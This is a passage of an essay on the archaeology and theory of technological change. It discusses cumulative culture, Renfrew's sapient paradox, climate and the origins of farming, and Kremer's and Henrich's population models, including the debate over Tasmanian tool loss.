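So hominins probably depended on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago, roughly twice the age of the oldest *Homo sapiens* fossils. Evidence of controlled fire and hearths becomes consistent in roughly the same period. If Vinding's unrepeatable step was the start of cumulative culture, its enormous results took a very long time to arrive, since farming began nearly 590,000 years later.

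The date is the latest possible one, because earlier hominins may have had complicated techniques for working wood or hide. The range for the last period covers the whole time since 600,000 years ago, so it can't by itself show whether there was another jump 50,000 years ago. More steps don't necessarily mean that individuals became more able, since people who inherit a good method can add to it without being cleverer than those who started it.

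The measure has weaknesses too. Paige and Perreault's *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years* uses published descriptions to record whether each of 33 techniques was present at a site. A technique counts the same whether it takes an hour or five years to learn, and a technology that archaeologists have described more thoroughly may appear more complex. The baseline is also uncertain. Novices in an experiment have grown up with knives, which may help them, but they spend only a short time on the task, whereas a hominin could experiment for a lifetime. If determined individuals could discover longer sequences than the novices did, cumulative culture began later than Paige and Perreault think.

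*Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* defines complexity by how much the steps in making a tool depend on one another, rather than by how many there are. By that measure, striking a flake involved four nested levels of action in the Oldowan, the earliest widespread toolkit, and six in the late form of the Acheulean, the toolkit that followed. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* also found deeper nesting in Acheulean toolmaking, but it found more separate rules in the Oldowan sequences. Which toolkit seems to require a more able maker therefore depends partly on the measure.

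### Can a mental switch turn off again?

The small stone blades of the Howiesons Poort, a South African toolkit, are a well-known example of an apparently advanced technology that people later gave up. Some of them, from about 70,000 years ago, look like parts of spears or even arrows. Project Syndicate, in a commentary on modern behaviour, notes that blade technologies also disappeared and reappeared repeatedly in Africa and the Near East. These losses are awkward for anyone who explains such tools by one change in the brain:

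1. Suppose a mutation gave people a new mental ability and spread through the whole population.
2. Their descendants would inherit it, whatever tools they happened to make.
3. If the ability were enough to produce the new tools, people should have gone on making them.
4. In some places people stopped, and others took up similar techniques thousands of years later.
5. So something other than ability affects whether people make these tools, and it could also explain why earlier people did not make them.

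Climate, local materials or the loss of skilled teachers in a small population could all be responsible.

A defender of the switch can reply that the mutation made the new tools possible but not inevitable. This is reasonable, since literate societies have sometimes lost writing without losing the capacity to read. But if beads require the new ability, the switch must have happened earlier, by 142,000 years ago, when someone made the beads at Bizmoune. American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* adds that archaeologists have linked pigments, pierced beads and burials to Neanderthals. If those finds are sound, the ability either arose twice or goes back to an ancestor of both groups, perhaps 400,000 to 700,000 years ago. Klein can avoid this by rejecting the older beads and accepting only elaborate ornaments and art, but then the Mbuti would also fail his test.

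The defender could also question whether these traditions really disappeared. *The Still Bay and Howiesons Poort at Sibudu and Blombos* found that people gave up the Howiesons Poort style gradually, and warned that archaeologists have sampled only fragments of what once existed. Some researchers think the Howiesons Poort and the Still Bay, another South African toolkit, each lasted less than 10,000 years, but *Neandertal Demise* describes newer dates that would make them last much longer. A tradition can also seem to vanish because nobody has dug in the right place. This is fair, but a defender who explains gaps after the supposed switch this way has to allow the same explanation for earlier gaps.

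The paleoanthropologist Ian Tattersall bases his argument on a change in the overall pattern, so isolated losses can't refute it. In *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language*, he observes that early innovations were followed by hundreds of thousands of years of little change, but from about 100,000 years ago new techniques began to build on one another. In *Two Cognitive Transitions Underlying the Capacity for Cultural Evolution*, Gabora and Smith (2018) suggest that this may have happened because people became able to move between focused, logical thought and looser, more associative thought. When they gave this ability to simulated agents that invented actions and copied their neighbours, the agents came up with better and more varied actions.

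The simulation supports the claim that such a change would have sped up invention, but it is not evidence that the change happened. Ogburn's compounding stock of inventions could also produce Tattersall's pattern without any change in the brain. A switch within the last 100,000 years is still possible, but the tools give us little reason to believe it happened.

### Explaining technology with itself

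Klein's reasoning has a more basic weakness, which is that it is circular. He argues that art and elaborate tools became common about 50,000 years ago because people had become more able. But the main evidence that people had become more able is that art and elaborate tools became common. *Recent Increase* explains the rarity of early inventions in the same circular way.

Inferring a cause from its effects is not always circular. A doctor can infer an infection from a fever and then say that the infection caused the fever, because she can test for the infection's other effects. A rise in mental ability should have other effects too. It might leave traces in genes or skulls, improve several unrelated skills at about the same time, and persist in descendants who moved elsewhere. Migration could also explain Mellars's dozen simultaneous changes in Europe, which at first looked like evidence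 of such a rise. Skulls and DNA provide evidence that is independent of technology, but they do not clearly show a jump in ability 50,000 years ago.

Defenders of the constant-brain argument can cite ornaments without circular reasoning, because even one deliberately made bead shows a minimum level of ability, no matter how slowly technology was changing at the time. But the bead is evidence only of the abilities needed to make and wear it, and leaves open whether its maker could have learned to farm or read.

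## Why did technology change so slowly if the ability was already there?

If people 70,000 years ago could have learned to farm, why did the first known farmers appear only about 11,000 years ago? This is Renfrew's sapient paradox. Renfrew has his own answer, while other researchers attribute the delay to the climate, the conditions in which children learned, or a lack of earlier inventions to build on.

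### Renfrew's two phases

In his 2005 lecture, Renfrew divided human development into two phases. During the "speciation phase", genes and culture changed together until our species emerged in Africa more than 100,000 years ago. In the "tectonic phase" that followed, which he named after the Greek word for carpenter, genetic change mattered much less, and people transformed their lives through what they built and learned.

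The length of the delay depends on where each phase begins. In the lecture, Renfrew dated the start of the tectonic phase to 50,000 to 60,000 years ago, when people spread out of Africa. In 2013, he dated our species to 200,000 years ago and the tectonic phase to only 10,000 years ago, and asked, "So what took so long?" *The sapient paradox* (Bownds, 2009) quotes a review in which the psychologist Merlin Donald puts the delay at well over 50,000 years. The delay could therefore be from about 50,000 to 190,000 years. The shorter figures are safer, because the evidence that people had a capacity like ours is much better for 70,000 years ago than for 200,000.

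Renfrew's explanation starts from the claim that a mind is more than a brain. People also think with the objects they handle and with what the philosopher John Searle calls institutional facts, such as those about money and marriage, which are true only because a community treats them as true. Renfrew argues that settled life produced many new institutional facts. People who build houses, sow fields and keep animals soon need rules about who owns them and who inherits them. People with stored goods to exchange need ways to compare quantities. About 4,000 years ago, people of the Indus Valley used stone cubes as weights. The cubes depend on the idea of weight, which Renfrew thinks must have begun with someone feeling two objects balance in their hands. Standard weights made standard rates of exchange possible, and coins followed in the sixth century BC.

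This is a plausible account of why change sped up after people settled, but it doesn't explain why they hadn't settled earlier. If it is right, settled life and shared symbols should come before rapid change. The evidence from the Near East fits this order well. People there lived in villages before they farmed, and they built shrines and made nearly life-sized human figures a few centuries before farming began. *From Pleistocene to Holocene* adds that the standard explanations of farming, which concern food, don't account for the large permanent settlements or the elaborate symbols.

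Settled life was not enough to bring about farming in Japan. The Jomon people lived there in settled villages and used huge amounts of pottery by 11,000 years ago, but the first clear signs of domesticated plants date from after about 3,000 years ago. In Mexico, meanwhile, people grew their first crop, squash, 10,000 years ago while still moving from place to place.

### An unfarmable climate

*Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2001) argues that farming could not have worked during the last ice age. The air held only about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, which plants need to grow, compared with about 250 at the start of the Holocene. Leaves grew more pores to take in the gas, but this made them lose more water in a climate that was already dry.

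The climate was also very unstable. Sea temperatures off California swung by about 8°C during the ice age, compared with about 2°C since. Some warm or cold spells lasted only a decade or two. Even today, countries lose roughly a tenth of their crops to bad weather. Richerson and colleagues suggest that droughts and floods that now come once a century might then have come once a decade. Foragers could eat whichever plants did well that year, but farmers who depended on barley would have starved when it failed. Stored grain can rarely feed people through several bad years in a row.

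People might have adapted given enough time, but living mainly on plants required a balanced diet, new tools and a new division of labour, which took thousands of years to work out. The climate explanation works only if people develop farming slowly compared with the swings in climate but quickly compared with the whole time they lived in the ice age. The evidence fits both conditions. In the Near East, people went from ordinary foraging to farming villages in about 4,000 years, after some 30,000 years in which people with modern behaviour had made no significant progress towards farming.

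The last cold spell is a stronger test of whether an unstable climate prevents farming. The Natufians, foragers of the eastern Mediterranean, had been living in villages and harvesting wild wheat and barley since about 14,500 years ago. If instability prevents farming, they should have become less settled when the cold and the climate swings returned about 12,900 years ago. They did return to a more mobile life, and their successors domesticated the same plants after the climate steadied about 11,600 years ago. Carbon dioxide kept rising throughout the cold spell, so the swings seem to have mattered apart from any effect of carbon dioxide.

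Other archaeologists think the cold spell had the opposite effect, because food shortages pushed the Natufians into their first attempts at cultivation. Richerson and colleagues reply that about 15 similar swings earlier in the ice age led no one to farm. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a shortage can push people towards farming only if they already know how to harvest and process wild grain. Radiocarbon dates are also unusually imprecise for the centuries around 11,600 years ago, so the order of events is hard to establish.

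The previous warm period, which began about 130,000 years ago, is a bigger problem for the climate explanation. Carbon dioxide stayed high for about 20,000 years, and some records suggest that the climate was steady for half of that time, although others suggest it was highly variable. Nobody is known to have farmed then. Richerson and colleagues think people were very likely "neither cognitively nor culturally capable" of developing agriculture. A defender of the constant-brain argument can't accept that people were cognitively incapable, because the argument assumes that ability has stayed the same for 200,000 years. They could reply that people had the ability but not the knowledge, but then climate is no longer the whole explanation.

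Climate also explains less about technology in general. Nobody needs reliable summers to invent a bow or a needle.

### Could crowding explain the delay?

Some archaeologists think people took up farming when there were too many of them to live by foraging. (Whether a larger population also produces more inventions is a separate question.) Richerson and colleagues tested the timing with a standard equation for population growth:

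d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*)

Here *N* is the number of people, *K* is the number the land can support, and *r* is the growth rate when food is plentiful. If *r* is 1 percent a year, a population grows from 1 percent of what the land can support to 99 percent in about 920 years. Even 10,000 people spreading across the whole Old World would fill it in about 1,400 years. If crowding were enough to make people farm, they should have begun tens of thousands of years earlier. Disasters could have kept the population low, but then the disasters would explain the delay.

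### Keeping what people already knew

The philosopher Kim Sterelny thinks technology changed slowly because inventions were hard to pass on. In *From hominins to humans*, Sterelny (2011) argued that people became behaviourally modern when each generation could pass on what it knew reliably and accurately enough for improvements to survive. This depends on the surroundings in which children learn as well as on their brains. According to Inhabiting the Anthropocene's *From hominins to humans* (2016), which quotes the paper, Sterelny compares these surroundings to a termite mound, because termites develop in a world that earlier termites built. His main example is apprenticeship, in which novices learn by doing among tools, materials and people that can guide them.

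Sterelny (2023), in *Niche Construction, Cumulative Culture, and the Social Transmission of Expertise*, points out that memorising a fixed set of movements isn't enough to track animals or make stone tools. A tracker has to interpret combinations of footprints she has never seen before, and no two stones break quite the same way. These skills take years of practice and help from others. Sterelny and Hiscock (2025), in *Farewell to Behavioural Modernity?*, cite research showing that a typical forager sees hundreds of other people making tools over a lifetime. But in a small, isolated band, a craft could disappear when two or three experts died.

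Small improvements in learning could have large effects even if nobody became more inventive, as in the earlier model of knowledge passed down between generations.

If poor learning conditions held people back, they should have lost techniques repeatedly, as seems to have happened with the Howiesons Poort blades. Sterelny and Hiscock describe another case, at a southern African site where people made flasks from ostrich eggs and heat-treated stone from about 90,000 to 80,000 years ago. Their distinctive technology then disappeared. According to *Language and other artifacts*, earlier innovations disappeared from the region about 60,000 years ago, and new ones appeared only 15,000 to 20,000 years later. Some of the new ones, from about 44,000 years ago, resemble the belongings of recent foragers, so people may have become better at preserving their techniques by then.

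But archaeologists judge how well people taught mainly from the tools that people went on making. If a tool's disappearance is the only evidence of poor teaching, then using poor teaching to explain the disappearance is circular, the same problem that weakened Klein's argument. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* found that cultural traits and ways of passing them on grew more complex together over 3.3 million years. This fits Sterelny's view but doesn't show which drove the other. Sterelny says that researchers can test his model only in "coarse, preliminary ways".

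His explanation also doesn't predict a particular date for the start of farming. If conditions for learning improved separately in each region, we would expect farming to begin at very different times.

### Inventions that need other inventions

Ogburn thought people invent more when they have more inventions to start from. Sterelny's 2023 paper gives examples. Once people have string, perhaps for snares, they can go on to make nets, bows, fire drills, bags and fitted clothes. Making the stone adzes of Papua involves shaping the stone, choosing wood that is strong and flexible, preparing glue and bindings, and fitting a piece of softer wood to absorb the shock. Hardly anyone could discover all of these steps alone, though one person could discover any one of them.

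Progress can look sudden when an invention depends on several earlier techniques. Suppose an invention needs five techniques, and a society has a 50 percent chance of knowing each one. The chance that it knows all five is only about 3 percent. If the chance of knowing each technique rises to 90 percent, which is less than double, the chance of knowing all five rises to about 59 percent, which is nearly twenty times as high.

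On this account, the ingredients of farming should appear one by one, long before farming itself, and they do. People at Ohalo II, a camp by the Sea of Galilee, made considerable use of wild plants during the ice age. *From Pleistocene to Holocene* reports that many features once associated with farming societies developed between 23,000 and 12,000 years ago. Richerson and colleagues accept that people had the basic technology for using plants at least 10,000 years before the Holocene, but they draw the opposite conclusion, that something else must have been missing if people had the ingredients for so long and did little with them.

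People began to farm in several regions, which makes the start of farming harder to explain by slow accumulation. If it had happened in only one region, it would be hard to disprove that the last few ingredients were the crucial ones, or that people needed time to combine them.

### Farming began many times

Richerson and colleagues count about ten independent origins of farming, seven of which archaeologists understand fairly well. Each group of first farmers grew different local plants, and none had farming neighbours when it began. In eastern North America, for example, people domesticated sunflowers and a native squash about 6,000 years ago, long before they adopted Mexican maize. The table lists some of these origins and, for comparison, three regions whose people never developed full farming independently, with dates in years before the present.

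| Region | Early reliance on plants, or first crop | Farming |
|---|---|---|
| Near East | 14,500 | About 11,000 |
| Northern China | 11,600 | By 8,500 |
| Central Mexico | 10,000 (squash) | About 6,000 |
| Japan | 10,500 | 2,500, with imported rice |
| California | 4,000 | None before Europeans arrived |
| Australia | 3,500 | None before Europeans arrived |

These dates make it hard to explain farming by a local change in minds. A mutation in the Near East could not have reached Mexico in time, because people had crossed into the Americas thousands of years earlier and had little or no contact with the Near East afterwards. Similar mental changes would have had to happen separately in each place within a few thousand years of each other, after people had lived apart for tens of thousands of years.

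If farming had been equally likely to begin at any time in the last 60,000 years, the chance that four independent origins would all fall in the last 11,600 years, about 19 percent of that period, would be roughly one in 700. This calculation uses four origins instead of seven because people reached the Americas too late for the three origins there to have occurred at any time in the full period. It does not rule out slow accumulation, which would make late dates more likely than early ones.

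If farming came from the slow accumulation of knowledge, different peoples must have accumulated it at very similar rates. Assuming they all started with the same knowledge 60,000 years ago, the people of the Near East took about 49,000 years to reach farming and those of eastern North America took about 54,000, a difference of only 10 percent. This is possible if local bursts and setbacks averaged out. But it would still be a coincidence that nobody began farming shortly before the ice age ended, whereas a worldwide change in climate would explain it.

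The evidence best fits the view that the climate prevented farming everywhere until about 11,600 years ago. But climate can't explain why some regions then took thousands of years longer than others to start farming, or why Californians and Australians did not take it up at all. The available plants, inherited techniques and social customs probably affected how soon people farmed once they could.

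### Is part of the delay an illusion?

Sterelny (2020), in *Demography and cultural complexity*, considers the possibility that brains kept evolving in ways that fossils don't easily show, and that technology followed. The mismatch between brains and technology would then be only apparent, which would resolve the paradox but also remove the main premise of the constant-brain argument.

People may also have been inventing more than archaeologists can see. Stibbard-Hawkes found that few of the things recent African foragers made from their own materials would last. Much of what foragers know never becomes an object. Some can recognise thousands of plants, and people in Arnhem Land in northern Australia manage their land with fire, taking account of wind, slopes, vegetation and season. When people first reached the ice-age landmass of Australia and New Guinea, they occupied most or all of it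 within a few thousand years, although its animals, plants and climates were very different from those they had known. They must have learned a lot quickly, even if their stone tools barely changed.

Capable people also may not naturally move towards farms and cities. Renfrew rejects the idea of a uniform path of progress, and notes that the cave art of France and Spain flourished for thousands of years and then disappeared. Foraging may have provided a better living than the earliest farming, so people could have understood how seeds grow and still had no reason to plant them.

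Richerson and colleagues have a good reply to this last point. Farmed land can support more people, so even if most people preferred to forage, the descendants of a single group that farmed would eventually outnumber and displace them. Farming is also much easier to detect than a wooden tool or a song, because domesticated grain looks different from wild grain and farming villages leave a lot of rubbish. The delay in farming is therefore real, but people may have invented more before it than the surviving evidence shows.

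### Necessary causes and limiting causes

Planer and Pain (2024), in *Expanding the causal menu*, use the example of lighting a fire with a match. The fire needs both the match and oxygen, but oxygen was there all along, so striking the match explains why the fire started when it did. Likewise, if innate capacity was there all along, it was necessary for farming but doesn't explain why farming began when it did.

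A forecaster needs to know whether more of a necessary cause would have helped. A cause is limiting if increasing it, with everything else unchanged, would speed up the result. Fire needs oxygen, but a lack of oxygen isn't what keeps an unlit pile of wood in the open air from burning. Once a candle is burning in a sealed jar, oxygen soon becomes the limit, and striking more matches won't help.

Let *a* be ability and *c* be some other factor, such as climate or accumulated knowledge. Here are two simple ways they could set the rate of change:

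- **A bottleneck:** the rate equals whichever of *a* and *c* is smaller.
- **A product:** the rate equals *a* × *c*.

Suppose *a* stays at 10 while *c* rises from 1 to 5. The rate rises fivefold under either rule, from 1 to 5 with a bottleneck and from 10 to 50 with a product. If *a* then doubles to 20, the rate stays at 5 with a bottleneck but doubles to 100 with a product. We can't determine which rule is right from a history in which ability never changed, so the delay before farming does not show that ability is unimportant.

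The explanations of the delay differ in how much extra ability would have helped. If the climate made farming impossible, more able people would also have had to wait, unless they could invent storage or irrigation good enough to withstand the swings in climate. That is close to a pure bottleneck for crops, but it explains little about technologies that don't depend on the weather. If Renfrew is right about property and money, a clever individual could not have sped up change much, because these ideas work only when a whole community shares them.

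Sterelny's explanation allows innate ability a larger role. Someone who learns faster needs fewer teachers, and someone who can work out a lost technique from a broken tool needs none. So innate ability could have helped limit progress, even though it wasn't what changed.

If people lacked the earlier inventions a technology depended on, greater ability would not have let them skip those inventions, but it might have helped them find each one sooner. People who found each one in half the time would have had everything they needed to invent farming in half the time, though they might still have had to wait for a suitable climate.

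## Does the number of connected minds set the pace?

If people twice as able could have found each invention in half the time, perhaps twice as many people could have done the same. The population has grown over the past 100,000 years, though brains may have stayed much the same. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the economist Michael Kremer (1993) collected estimates of about 1 million people in 300,000 BC, 4 million in 10,000 BC and 5.3 billion in 1990.

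A larger population could speed up technological change in two ways. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* argues that a larger population has more potential inventors and is less likely to lose a technique by chance. Kremer modelled the first effect and Henrich the second.

### More people, more inventions

Using a technique does not use it up. Inventing a plough takes the same effort whether ten people go on to plough with it or ten million. Kremer's model combines this with the idea that food limits population:

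1. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, however many other people there are. Twice as many people therefore make twice as many inventions.
2. Each invention improves technology by the same proportion. If *p* is the population and *g* is each person's inventiveness, technology grows at the rate *gp*.
3. When technology improves, people can feed more children, and the population grows until income per person falls back to its old level.
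4. So the growth rate of the population is proportional to the growth rate of technology.
5. The growth rate of the population is therefore proportional to the population itself.

The fourth step depends on how much each extra worker adds. Kremer writes total output as *Apᵃ*, where *A* is the level of technology and *a* is less than 1, because more people have to share the same land. Output per person then stays level only if *p* grows 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast as *A*. If *a* is two-thirds, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports about 3 percent more people. The full result is

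(1/*p*) d*p*/d*t* = *gp*/(1 − *a*)

Kremer's model produces much faster growth than compound interest. A population that always grows at 0.1 percent a year doubles every 693 years. In Kremer's model, the growth rate doubles whenever the population does, so a population growing at 0.1 percent a year will be growing at 0.2 percent after one doubling and 0.4 percent after two. The first doubling takes 500 years, the second 250 and the third 125. All the later doublings fit into the next 125 years, so the model gives an infinite population after 1,000 years.

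In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and extrapolated it, presumably as a joke, to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Kremer's fuller model does not predict an infinite population, because once technology improves faster than people can multiply, income rises, and richer people eventually have fewer children. World population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s.

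Ogburn's compounding stock of inventions could also make growth speed up, regardless of population. Kremer calculated that for this to explain the whole population record on its own, each doubling of technology would have to raise technology's growth rate about eightfold. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise nearly that much. The effect might have been stronger in the distant past, but Kremer thinks this unlikely, since modern science relies more on earlier discoveries than tinkering did.

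### How well does the model fit prehistory?

Kremer found that population size accounted for about 92 percent of the variation in population growth rates since a million years ago. But nearly all of that variation is recent, because early growth rates were all close to zero. If people's inventiveness had stayed constant, the growth rate divided by population should have stayed constant too. On Kremer's figures, that ratio was about 0.2 percent a year per billion people between 300,000 and 25,000 BC, about 7 percent between 4000 and 3000 BC, and about 0.5 percent at the start of the twentieth century.

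The early population figures are rough guesses. If they are right, population grew about 30 times as fast, relative to its size, among early farmers and their neighbours as among ice-age foragers. The calculation already accounts for the number of people, so that can't explain the difference, but a better climate for farming could.

The model does make the long wait before farming less surprising. By the same estimates, people lived a combined total of about 530 billion years between 300,000 and 25,000 BC. A population the size of 1990's would live that many years in a century. If inventions depend on how much thinking people do, those 275,000 years should have produced about as many inventions as one modern century, or fewer, since early people lived in small, scattered groups and most could never hear of each other's ideas.

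### Regions cut off by rising seas

A correlation between large populations and advanced technology doesn't show which caused the other, because better technology also feeds more people. Kremer therefore looked for populations whose relative sizes did not depend on their later inventions. When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BC, rising seas nearly ended contact between five regions. If these regions started with similar technology and similar population densities, the larger ones had more people and should have advanced faster.

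| Region | Land area (million km²) | People around 1500 (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.02–0.07 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

By 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with farming, cities and elaborate calendars, followed by the foragers of Australia and then those of Tasmania, who had fewer kinds of tools. The people of Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania, had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology had nothing to do with land area, the four inhabited regions would have a one in 24 chance of ranking in the same order by technology as by land area. Including Flinders Island lowers the chance to one in 120.

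Those odds are weaker evidence than they seem, because larger land areas have not only more people but also more varied climates and more plants and animals that people might domesticate. A drought could also have wiped out the people of a small island, whatever they knew. The model also underestimates the population of the Americas. Kremer calculated that the region should have had about 0.06 people per square kilometre in 1500, but his own estimate of the actual figure is six times as high, and other estimates are higher still. He suggests that farming may have been a group of related inventions that came quickly once people had made the first few.

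### How people can lose a skill

In Kremer's simple model, technology can't go backwards, but it seems to have done so in Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, when land joined the two. Rising seas later cut them off, and according to Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, their isolation was the longest known in human history.

When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. The Aboriginal peoples across the Bass Strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and several kinds of net. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that Tasmanians had once had more kinds of tool. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 from about 4,000 years ago, and none from after about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappeared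 from Tasmanian sites at about the same time.

Henrich assumed that Tasmanians were as able as anyone else. His model shows how they could have lost useful skills anyway:

1. Everyone in each new generation tries to copy the most skilled person.
2. Copying is hard, so a typical learner ends up less skilled than that person by an amount *α* (alpha).
3. Learners' results also vary, because of mistakes, experiments and lucky guesses. *β* (beta) measures how widely they vary.
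4. A few learners may do better than the person they copied. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be.
5. The next generation copies the new expert.

If *N* people learn from one another, the change in average skill from one generation to the next is

Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Here *z* is average skill and ln is the natural logarithm. The number 0.577 is a mathematical constant that comes from the curve Henrich used for learners' results, which has a long tail of unusually good ones. The first term is the loss from imperfect copying, and the second is the gain from having many learners and picking the best. Skill improves if the second is larger. The two balance at a critical population of

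*N*\* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 0.577)

The ratio *α*/*β* measures how hard a skill is to copy. This table compares three skills in a population of 4,000 learners and one of 800, which is Henrich's rough estimate for Tasmania. (He started from 4,000 inhabitants, then took out the children, the oldest adults and, because men and women did different work, half of the rest.)

| *α*/*β* | Critical population | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | With 800 learners |
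|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 616 | +1.87*β* | +0.26*β* |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.87*β* | −0.74*β* |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.13*β* | −1.74*β* |

When the population of learners falls from 4,000 to 800, people still improve at the easiest skill, but more slowly, and they begin to lose the moderately difficult one. This could explain why Tasmanians' stone tools became slightly finer while their bone tools disappeared. The hardest skill declines even among 4,000 people, so they could never have developed it this way.

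*Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (Henrich 2006) uses an archery class to show that ratios like these are not absurd. A grandmaster who scores 150 trains 1,000 novices, and a typical graduate scores 30. That makes *α* 120, and Henrich sets *β* at 20, which gives a ratio of 6. By his formula, the best graduate should score about 180, making them a better grandmaster than the last. If the class has only ten novices, the best should score about 88, and the standard collapses within a generation.

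### Did Tasmanians lose their hardest skills?

The model predicts that people in a shrinking population lose their hardest skills first. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues argue that this did not happen in Tasmania. Bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the broken end on a rough surface. Long after they gave up bone points, Tasmanians were weaving baskets, building bark canoes and waterproof shelters, mining ochre and stringing shell necklaces. Kremer mentions that they probably invented a simple boat about 4,000 years ago, around the time bone tools disappeared.

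The rest of Henrich's list is less certain. He wrote that Tasmanians had lost or never developed boomerangs, nets and barbed spears. If they never had them, there was no loss to explain. The archaeologist Everett Bassett has suggested that even the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered. Henrich replies that this would not explain why fish bones disappear from the sites while seal bones continue to appear.

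He has a better answer about the bone points. Tasmanians had probably used some of their bone tools to make warm clothing, but when Europeans met them, they wore a single wallaby skin over their shoulders and greased their bodies. Sewing a fitted garment is much harder than sharpening a bone. If sewing was the skill they lost, the model's prediction could still be right, but archaeologists can't easily check because clothing rots.

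The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that Tasmanians might have had good reasons to use simple tools. According to Henrich, Read reasoned that complicated tools take a lot of practice, which may not be worth the time, depending on the climate and the available prey. Henrich objected that on an island without boomerangs, nobody could have judged whether learning to throw one was worth the time. He also pointed to Tierra del Fuego, which is colder than Tasmania. People there hunted seals and birds as Tasmanians did, but they made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven different tools.

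To separate climate from isolation, Henrich compared the most complicated food-getting tools of Tasmanians with those of other foragers. For each people, he took the tool with the most parts in each of four categories and added up the parts. A measure of how warm a place is over the year accounted for half the differences in scores, with foragers in colder places making more complicated tools. Given their climate, Tasmanians should have scored about 27, but they scored 7. The Tiwi, who lived on islands off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland, scored 6 instead of the expected 15. People on Groote Eylandt, another island off the northern coast, kept in touch with the mainland and came close to the score expected from their climate.

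This is good evidence that climate alone doesn't explain Tasmania's simple tools. It is weaker evidence for Henrich's explanation, because he chose this measure after Read had used others and found no effect of population. The Andaman Islanders also had more complicated tools than expected. Henrich suggests they had been in contact with Asia, but admits the evidence for this is thin.

### Who learns from whom?

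Henrich's model assumes that everybody can find and copy the most skilled person on the island. Both Read and Vaesen's team consider this unrealistic. Henrich calls the assumption cautious, because people who can copy only a local expert have a smaller group to learn from, which should make losses of skill even more likely.

That reply shows that losses could still happen, but the critics ask whether population size would still matter. In Vaesen's simulations, population size did not matter when learners copied whatever most people did or copied only their parents. When they copied someone at random, it mattered only within a certain range of sizes. Several studies of small-scale societies have found that children learn mostly from their parents, although Henrich thinks some of them used poor methods.

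Henrich had already considered the case where some people copy the best person and the rest copy a parent. His equation gives the same critical population as when everyone copies the best person, but skills change more slowly. This holds only if children learn from their parents without any loss on average, which seems optimistic for a skill that is hard to copy from an expert. The effect of population therefore depends on whether people sometimes seek out skilled people other than their parents. Many probably do, at least as adults. For example, some Fijian villagers prefer to learn about fishing and medicinal plants from people who are skilled in those areas.

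Vaesen and colleagues also point out that skill depends on practice. A small community could practise longer, trade for what it can't make or accept a smaller catch. In Henrich's account, people replace the difficult tool with a simpler one, but that is only one possible response.

### Accurate copying and spare apprentices

People can also keep a technique for longer by copying it more accurately. Suppose one person in each generation learns a technique from one person in the last, with a 90 percent chance of getting it right. The technique will last ten generations on average, or about 250 years. If the chance rises to 95 percent, it will last 20 generations, because the chance of failure is halved. Another two and a half percentage points would double the time again.

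A second apprentice helps even more. If two people in each generation try to learn, each with an independent 90 percent chance of succeeding, both fail only 1 percent of the time, and the technique lasts 100 generations on average. Extra people can make up for poor copying, as long as they don't all make the same mistake or die in the same accident.

*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* describes a simulation in which accurate copying had to evolve. When most individuals initially learned from others, knowledge accumulated under a wide range of conditions once copying was more than about 85 percent accurate. When most initially learned alone, copying had to be nearly perfect. The simulation was deliberately unfavourable to social learning, so these figures probably overstate how accurate copying must be. The simulation also suggests why other apes have not accumulated knowledge as people have.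 Learning from others brings little benefit when nobody around you knows much, so natural selection may not favour it.

Accurate copying preserves techniques but doesn't improve them. In Henrich's equation, perfect copying would make both *α* and *β* zero, so skill would never change. Some of the variation that leaves most learners less skilled than their teacher also lets a few surpass the teacher.

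### Groups in the laboratory

In a 2013 experiment, Maxime Derex and colleagues varied group size directly by having people play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The players saw how to make an arrowhead, which was simple, and a fishing net, which was much harder. They then made their own over a series of turns and could look at how others in their group had done it. In larger groups, players' knowledge deteriorated less, they improved the existing designs more often, and they were more likely to keep making both objects.

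This is the best evidence that group size can cause the difference, because the experimenters chose the size of each group and gave all the players the same task. But the groups were tiny, and the game was far shorter than any real apprenticeship. The important comparison in the table above is between populations with hundreds of learners and populations with thousands, and no experiment has tested that.

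*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such experiments, reports that groups were also more likely to accumulate improvements when people could teach or talk to one another. Groups in which only some members were in contact sometimes did well too. When everyone can see everyone else's work, they may all copy the same early success and stop trying alternatives. Close connections can therefore offset some of the benefit of having more minds.

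### Islands and foragers' toolkits

In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared fishing tools across ten island societies in Oceania, using records from around the time of early European contact. Larger populations generally had more kinds of tool, and more complicated ones. Hawaii had about 275,000 people and 71 kinds of tool, while Malekula, in what is now Vanuatu, had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds. The Trobriand Islands were an exception, with only 19 kinds despite having about 8,000 people and frequent contact with their neighbours.

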